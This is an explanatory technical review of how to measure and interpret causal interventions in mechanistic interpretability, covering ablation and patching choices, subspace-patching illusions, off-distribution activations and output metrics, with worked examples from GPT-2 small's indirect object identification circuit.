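# Metrics for Evaluating Interpretability Claims: Causal Effect Strength, Intervention Specificity and Circuit Modularity

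## What interpretability claims say and how interventions test them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Its findings usually pair a part with a function, such as copying names or making the model refuse a request. Researchers test such claims by intervention, which means changing the part while the network runs and watching the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can read and overwrite any number inside a neural network exactly. Such control is unusual; nobody can measure and manipulate every variable in an economy or a weather system, for example.

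These experiments are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. An intervention may barely change the output, or it may disrupt several other functions along with the one in the claim. Evaluators therefore measure causal effect strength (how much the intervention changes), specificity (whether it changes only the function in the claim) and modularity (how separable the parts that serve different functions are).

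### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. The layer's attention heads go first: each head decides how much weight to give the current and earlier positions, and copies a weighted mix of information from them. Then an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

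h′ = h(previous layer) + Attention(h(previous layer))

h(this layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since layers only add, the final vector is the input's vector plus the outputs of every head and block. The model converts this vector into one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how likely each token is to come next.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a feature identified by a separately trained tool. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a behaviour. Each component's output depends on the outputs of earlier ones, so removing one may change later ones, even though the additive structure makes it natural to discuss components one at a time.

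### One task, one ablation, one patch

After the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does it. The model is tiny by current standards, but its circuit for this task is still a common test case.

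A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do roughly this. Duplicate Token Heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

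The team scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. When the difference is 3.56, the model assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value meant to remove its information. Wang and colleagues used the component's average activation over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about the answer. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, to about 3.38, although it should have ruined performance on the task if those heads write the answer. Other heads, which the team named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying.

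Activation patching instead copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. It uses a matched pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ in the detail that determines the correct answer. Here is how a patch on the four S-Inhibition Heads works with the running example as the clean prompt.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Save what the four heads output.
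2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite those heads' outputs with the saved ones. Let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Read off the logit difference, still counting "Mary" as correct.

Across the dataset, this patch changed the average from 3.55 to −3.16. With the prompt unchanged, the model's output now favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend patching over ablation because the pair of prompts controls what varies. With the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an ablated component might matter because it detects that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it cannot find components that respond the same way to both prompts.

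### Effects, necessity and sufficiency

Both experiments produce the same kind of number. Barez and colleagues define the intervention effect as the output measure without the intervention minus the measure with it, averaged over inputs. For a set of components S, an output measure M and inputs x:

effect(S) = average over x of [M(x) − M(x with S replaced)]

Ablating the Name Mover Heads has an effect of about 0.18 logits, and patching the S-Inhibition Heads has an effect of 6.71. An effect can also be negative. Two heads in the same circuit lower the correct name's logit, so replacing their direct contribution to the output raises the logit difference.

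The Name Mover Heads are important despite the figure of 0.18. The ablation tested necessity, which Barez and colleagues score as the share of performance lost when a set of components S is ablated. They score sufficiency as the share that remains when everything outside S is ablated. The Name Mover Heads get 0.05 for necessity. The full 26-head circuit gets 0.87 for sufficiency, because the model kept a logit difference of about 3.10 with the heads outside the circuit ablated and the MLP blocks left intact.

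Patching can test for necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can pick out different components. If a behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. The Name Mover Heads and their backups behave much like this second case, which is why ablating the Name Mover Heads alone has so little effect.

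Restoring activations also has a limitation, because a late component's clean activation already reflects the effects of every earlier component that feeds it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head passes "Nobel" to a later neuron. Patching in the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, even though the head is essential in a normal run. Showing that a component is sufficient to restore the answer is therefore a weaker finding than showing that it is sufficient with everything else ablated.

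### From correlation to mechanism

To judge how strong a claim a result such as an effect of 6.71 supports, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A and B go together. The next, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual, concerns whether B would have been different for a particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

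Interpretability claims divide a little more finely than that.

| Claim | Example from the name task | Evidence it needs | Pearl's rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The more a Name Mover Head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit | Recorded activations | Association |
| Decodability | A classifier can read the repeated name off the activations | Accuracy on unseen prompts, compared with a classifier trained on random labels | Association |
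| Intervention effect | Patching the S-Inhibition Heads lowers the logit difference by 6.71 | An ablation or patch on stated prompts | Intervention |
| Specific causal contribution | These heads matter for this task and much less for others | The same intervention on other tasks, and on comparison components | Intervention |
| Mechanistic role | These heads signal to the Name Mover Heads which name to avoid | Interventions on each step of the proposed algorithm, and tests of rival explanations | Counterfactual, if the claim is that this is the one mechanism |

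The easiest mistake is to infer that a model uses information because it can be decoded. If a classifier can predict sentiment from a layer's activations with 92% accuracy, the layer contains information about sentiment, but the model may never use it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that how easily a property could be decoded did not correlate with its importance to the task.

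An intervention shows little more than whether a component matters under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the Name Mover Heads. If patching it shifts the answer, a researcher may say that intervening on head 9.6 changes this behaviour on these prompts, but not that the head is *the* mechanism, because other routes may exist, as they do in this circuit.

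An effect on one task also does not show that a component is specific to that task. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes induction heads, which earlier research had linked to a different task, continuing sequences that have already appeared in the text. Ablating these heads could well impair both tasks.

Geiger and colleagues give the most exact standard for a mechanistic role. The claim is that an algorithm people can understand faithfully simplifies the network. To test it, a researcher changes a step of the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the two still agree.

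Joshi and colleagues also place necessity on the counterfactual rung, which they say ordinary patching cannot reach, though they call testing in both directions a practical step towards it. This seems too strict for a single prompt. A network's forward pass is deterministic, so rerunning the same prompt with a specified replacement in head 9.6 shows what the model would have computed with that replacement. But "without head 9.6" has no single meaning, because the replacement could be zero, an average or a value from another prompt. They are also right about uniqueness, since patching one component cannot rule out a second route.

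In a pilot study of 50 papers, the same team judged that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording that could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, a paper called a patching result "the circuit" or wrote that a component "encodes" something. The figure is uncertain because language models did the coding, agreement between them was only moderate, and the scheme put "encodes" on the top rung whatever the writer meant by it. Recoding the cases that rested purely on conventional phrasing lowered the share to 47%. The study did not test whether the findings were right.

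### What a number needs beside it

An effect size is ambiguous without a stated intervention, input distribution and output measure. Experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads show how much the intervention matters. Wang and colleagues patched these four heads from several kinds of corrupted prompt, and the results below all start from the same average of 3.55. The example prompts are illustrative variants of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

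| Corrupted prompt | What differs about the repeated name | Logit difference after the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Paul and Anna…, Paul gave… | Unrelated name, same position | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| When Mary and John…, Mary gave… | Other name, same position | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| When Mary and John…, John gave… | Same name, other position | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| When John and Mary…, Mary gave… | Other name, other position | −3.16 | 6.71 |

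Two researchers could correctly report effects of 1.10 and 6.71 for the same heads if they used different corrupted prompts. The difference shows that these heads mainly carry the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser degree, its identity, but readers can see this only if the report includes the corrupted prompts. The necessity score for the last row is 1.89, which makes no sense as a share of performance lost. It exceeds 1 because the patch removed the right information and also inserted the opposite information.

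The choice of inputs matters just as much. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the correct name again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final clause. The model's average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23% of prompts instead of 0.7%. An effect of one logit is therefore 28% of the average difference on the original prompts and 81% on the new ones. The S-Inhibition Heads also began attending to the extra "Mary", so it is unclear whether the circuit does the same thing on both sets.

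GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but the correct name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. Different prompts may explain part of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%, but the output measures also differ in what they can detect. The logit difference compares only the two names, so an ablation that made the model predict "the" every time could leave the difference at 3.56 while next-word accuracy fell to zero.

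## Choosing an intervention and checking what it changes

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when run on its own. This score measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in the same model with other reasonable kinds of ablation and found that the score depended on which kind they used. Under one of them, the median score was well over 100%.

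An evaluator has to decide what to replace, what to put in its place and in which direction to patch. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all of these choices the same way.

### What to replace

Node ablation, the least selective option, replaces a component's whole output. If the component is an S-Inhibition Head, the replacement reaches the Name Mover Heads, but also every later MLP block and the final logits. Node ablation can therefore show whether the component matters at all, but not which route its effect takes.

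Edge ablation changes only the input that one component receives from another. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract the S-Inhibition Head's normal output from the input of a single Name Mover Head and add the replacement there, while every other component still receives the original output. This tests whether that one connection matters. The S-Inhibition Head's other connections stay intact, so a small effect doesn't show that the head is unimportant.

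Path ablation follows a whole chain of components from input to output. GPT-2 small has about 10^17 such chains even without counting token positions separately, so researchers can choose only a few to test.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. The median above 100% came from ablating edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Either the removed edges normally weaken this tendency, or their replacement values strengthen it.

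Token position matters because a head can do different things at different points in the prompt. For example, Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", and S-Inhibition Heads act at the end. Ablating a head at one position tests whether the model needs it there, without changing what it does at other positions. Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they ablated at every position instead of following the positions in the circuit.

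The narrowest target is a single direction in a component's activation, which researchers often take to represent one feature. A patch along that direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers can use it to test a more precise claim than they could by patching the whole component, but it can also produce an effect that the whole component never has.

### What to put in its place

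| Replacement | Question it answers | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the model need this output at all? | Nothing from the component, though later layers may never have met a zero there |
| Mean over reference prompts | Does the model need what varies among those prompts? | Whatever the reference prompts have in common, such as their grammar |
| Value from another prompt (resample ablation) | Does the model need the details that differ between the two prompts? | Whatever the two prompts share, plus the other prompt's own details |
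| Optimal constant | How well could the model do with no prompt-specific information from this component? | The most helpful signal that is the same for every prompt |

Zero is not a neutral value for many components. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector. Zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the head's output, while mean and resample ablation keep it. For the name task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that prediction as given.

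Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because other researchers compiled it from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt, so resampling it changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. An earlier benchmark counted this edge as part of the true circuit, as zero ablation requires, but tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use or approximate resampling. All three therefore seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires as the correct answer, and ran all three algorithms on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

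On the name task, resampling gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation.

Faithfulness also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added prompts to the reference set. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven per sentence template. An average over so few prompts probably still contains information about the specific names in them, which then distorts the rest of the model's computation.

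### Removing information without adding any

A replacement can hurt performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement inserts false information, such as a signal that the repeated name is "Paul" when every other component indicates "John". Researchers studying a component's importance want to measure deletion alone.

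Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the single constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of Loss(M(x with the component set to a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's output, so the loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

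Suppose a model outputs a component's activation, which is 1 on three quarters of prompts and 5 on the rest, and the loss is the absolute error. Zero ablation gives an average loss of 2. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 2 and gives a loss of 1.5, as does resampling. The best constant is 1, which gives a loss of 1. The component carries the same information in all four tests, so any loss above 1 comes from a poor choice of replacement.

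If a replacement value is chosen without regard to the prompt, the average loss can't be lower than it would be with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant. Resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. This limit doesn't apply to patching from a matched prompt, because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one and the replacement may still carry useful information.

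On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block caused 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. So by Li and Janson's account, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect was spoofing.

The hand-found circuit also looked worse under the other ablation methods than under optimal ablation. With the other methods, an algorithm could find smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than it, while under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

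This is good evidence that ordinary ablations exaggerate damage, but a fitted constant can be far from the values the component normally takes, because the definition doesn't restrict it. The constant could also do part of the task. If the answer were "Mary" on every prompt, a constant could make the model output "Mary", and the component that normally finds the name would look unnecessary. The method therefore needs prompts with varied answers and a separate set of prompts for the final score.

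### Which way to patch

Corrupting a single component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. For a circuit, a researcher can corrupt or restore either the circuit or everything outside it, which makes four tests.

| Starting prompt | What to replace | Source of the new activations | What should happen if the circuit is right |
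|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit | Clean prompt | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else | Corrupted prompt | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Everything else | Clean prompt | The model still fails |

Miller and colleagues point out that the middle two tests aren't interchangeable, although in both the circuit should reproduce the full model's answer. When a researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run, components outside the circuit keep running and can help carry the restored signal to the output. When the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, clean information can reach the output only through the circuit.

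The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. If the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

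They also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. Prompts that mention the repeated name first scored consistently higher than prompts that mention it second, so changing the mix of prompts would also change the average. The circuit can therefore behave quite unlike the model on many prompts even when the average score is 87%.

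### How patching a direction can mislead

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and copies only that amount. If a is the activation from the source prompt and b the one from the prompt being run, the result is

patched b = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of a component's activation can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose the activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers ignore the first number and add 3 logits to the answer "John" for each unit of the second. The second number is 0 on every natural prompt, so the component normally has no effect on the answer.

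1. Choose the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71).
2. Measure both activations along it. A gives 0.71 and B gives −0.71, a gap of 1.41.
3. Patch from A into B by adding 1.41 × v, which is (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1).
4. Let the later layers run. They read a 1 where they had always read a 0, and the logit for "John" rises by 3.

Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. The first number differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. They call the second number's direction dormant, because that number can affect the output but is the same for both prompts. The diagonal direction combines the two, so it looks like a feature that varies between the prompts and affects the output.

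They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the name-position signal that passes from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between those heads but contributes little. The team used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. They ran it on the MLP block's internal activations and on the residual stream just after layer 8. The figures are the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

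| What the patch replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Unlike the residual stream results, the MLP results conflict with each other. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The MLP compresses 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation don't affect its output.

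In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They see the result as ordinary for distributed representations, because natural activations also vary in disconnected directions and a faithful direction may well include some of that variation.

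They return to a toy network from the original paper to show that the test can reject a good explanation. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number plainly carries the signal. Copying it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, so a direction that everyone accepts seems to lose 80% of its effect.

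That loss occurs because the remaining direction has a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the direction to a length of 1 makes the loss smaller, and the same patch then gives 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction in this network also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction. So we can't tell from this toy network whether the test works.

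Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also note that a model's logit difference can halve when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. That matters less here, since the average difference started at about 3.5 logits and the patch removed roughly 1.6. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction may not generalize to any other fact.

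The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result: intervening in the MLP block flipped about 4% of answers, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They also concluded that the MLP block carries hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, then joined the original team for the conference version. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) kept the word "illusion" but added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

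The MLP direction can influence the output, but the result for the whole MLP block counts heavily against the claim that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, which would reconcile the whole-block result with the claim. But they also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch along a direction in the original block is poor evidence that the block has learned anything about them.

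### Activations outside their normal range

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on a natural prompt, and this problem isn't limited to directions inside MLP blocks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured activations after three common interventions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into features), and patching along directions found by distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

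Geometry explains part of this. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

Such a shift can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, and they construct a small network where this happens. Adding the average difference between classes A and B moves both class-B inputs into class A, so the intervention appears to succeed on both when judged by outputs alone. One input changes class through a unit that natural class-A inputs also use, but the other changes only because of a unit that is silent on every natural input.

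A patch can also look harmless on one set of prompts but change the answer on another, so Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations and to repeat it in other contexts. They also trained distributed alignment search with a penalty for moving activations away from their natural distribution. A small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy, though they warn that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

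*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score other models' answers), roughly uses the size of the shift as a warning sign. It measures each patched activation's distance from the natural average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary, and flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two scores. This label can be wrong, because a large effect may come through the model's normal mechanism. The default threshold is also doubtful for activations made up of many numbers. An ordinary activation with 768 numbers has a distance of about 28 by this formula, so almost everything would be flagged.

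Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such warning signs by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. They then switched the pathways off to find out which successful patches had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making verbs agree with their subjects.

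Liu and Chen scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a success through the wrong mechanism above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a large one.

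Their own detector uses the activations of later MLP neurons after the patch. It records each neuron's range on natural prompts with the same answer, reruns the patched model with every neuron held within that range, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It did much worse, 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A variant that also checks combinations helped in most of those cases but failed on pronouns in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

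The experiment also shows why directions found by optimization need extra care. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, and 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

How often this happens in unmodified models matters more, because those are the models researchers normally study. In the four tested, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The clearest exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B when the team barred the search from the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement then looked suspicious, although without a planted pathway nobody can confirm that they used the wrong mechanism.

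This makes the problem look rare for ordinary patches, but the check would miss most cases in which every neuron stays in range, since it catches at most 2.6% of planted cases of that kind. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already recommended patching, so the low rate is weak evidence about directions inside an MLP block.

### Checks before reading a result

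Most of these checks take a few extra runs, and the first three should come before anyone looks at an effect size.

1. Patch a run with its own activations. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding. If it moves, the code is doing something other than copying values.
2. Compare every activation with and without the patch. Everything that the model computes before the patched point should be identical, and at that point only the chosen component, token position or direction should differ. A misplaced hook, the piece of code that overwrites an attention head's output, can easily change the wrong thing.
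3. Replace the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, with the corrupted run's values. The model should now give exactly the corrupted run's output. If it doesn't, the patch is incomplete or the two prompts don't line up token for token.
4. Repeat the test with a second replacement value and a larger reference set. If a component matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the model may need only its constant output.
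5. For a direction, also patch the whole component, and use prompts that played no part in finding the direction. A large effect from the direction and almost none from the component suggests a dormant pathway.
6. Measure how far the patch moves the activation, then hold later neurons within their natural ranges and see whether the effect survives. Try prompts of a different kind as well, since a model may use a different circuit when the statistics of its input change.

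## Measuring the size of a causal effect

An intervention can look large by one output measure and negligible by another. Suppose a toy model has only three possible next tokens, with logits of 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 3 for "the". The table shows the effects of interventions that change the logits of one or both names by 2.

| Intervention | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" | Top answer | KL divergence |
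|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 71% | −0.35 | Mary | 0 |
| Lower "Mary" by 2 | 1 | 24% | −1.41 | the | 0.47 |
| Raise "John" by 2 | 1 | 58% | −0.55 | Mary | 0.13 |
| Lower both names by 2 | 3 | 27% | −1.33 | the | 0.46 |
| Lower "John" by 2 | 5 | 73% | −0.32 | Mary | 0.04 |

Lowering the logit for "Mary" and raising the logit for "John" each reduce the logit difference to 1, but only lowering "Mary" changes the model's top prediction. Lowering both logits by the same amount leaves the difference at 3, even though the model now predicts "the".

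### What each output measure hides

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets the highest score, either among all tokens or among a stated set of options. It can miss large changes in the logits. If the correct name, "Mary", scores 3.5 logits above "John" on every prompt, an ablation that removes 3 of those logits leaves accuracy on the two-way choice at 100%. If the wrong name scores 3 logits higher, a patch that narrows the gap to 0.5 leaves accuracy at zero. A model that has lost all information about the names still gets about half of the two-way choices right by chance. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when many components contribute to an answer, accuracy can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold. They think accuracy is better suited to the final test of a circuit than to the search for one.

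A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit can therefore raise its probability from 30% to 76%, or only from 99% to 99.9%.

Probability also can't drop below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found an example of this on the name task. They restored one head at a time in a corrupted run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. The corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 3%, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 3 points. Detection required a drop of 2.7 points. Head 11.10, which normally lowers the correct name's logit, produced a drop of 2.2 points and went undetected. Logit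 difference and KL divergence both detected it.

The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effects at the last token of the landmark's name added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The logit difference thus gives much weaker support to an earlier study's claim that models process facts at that last token.

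Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It tracks the logit closely while the answer is unlikely, but flattens out as the probability approaches 1. Like probability, it can't distinguish a component that favors "Mary" from one that favors names in general.

The logit difference separates them, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. It is also close to a sum of the components' contributions, so a head that adds 1 logit gets about the same credit whatever the other heads do. Both early guides recommend it for these reasons. But it ignores all other tokens, and it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. In the toy model, lowering the logit of "John" by 2 adds 2 to the logit difference but only 2 percentage points to the probability of "Mary". An evaluator should therefore also look at the two logits separately.

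KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole output distribution before the intervention, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects the switch to "the" that the logit difference misses. However, it has no sign, so an intervention that improves the answer counts as a deviation just like one that harms it. Changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task also count.

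These disagreements also occur with real prompts. When Wang and colleagues added an extra mention of the correct name, the logit difference fell by 65%, but the name's probability fell only from 49% to 36%. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, while the correct name's probability rose by 10 percentage points.

Later researchers have mostly kept the logit difference but adapted it to tasks with more than two answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model chooses among ten levels of confidence, and the measure is the original level's logit minus the average logit of the other nine. Because it uses an average, the measure can stay high even when another level overtakes the original. For example, if the original level's logit is 5 higher than each of the others and one of them rises by 9, the model's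 answer changes but the measure only drops from 5 to 4. The study also counts how often the first output token changes, which would detect this.

Other tasks have many correct answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any ending from 42 to 99 is valid. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores this task by the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. This gives the model credit for any valid year, but the score again has a ceiling and a floor because it uses probabilities.

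### Normalized recovery

A logit difference of 2 after a patch means little without knowing where the model started. When researchers copy clean activations into a corrupted run, they usually report the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the gap. Converting each difference to a probability for "Mary" in a choice between only the two names gives 95.3%, 26.9% and 88.1%, so the same patch recovers 61.2 / 68.4, or 89.5%. Recovery is higher in probability because the remaining step, from a logit difference of 2 to 3, is a quarter of the gap in logits but only about a tenth of the gap in probability.

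A patch can score well by breaking the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that makes the output more uniform raises the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the names would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 25%. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, its logit difference is often roughly the negative of the clean prompt's, and the same patch would score about 50%.

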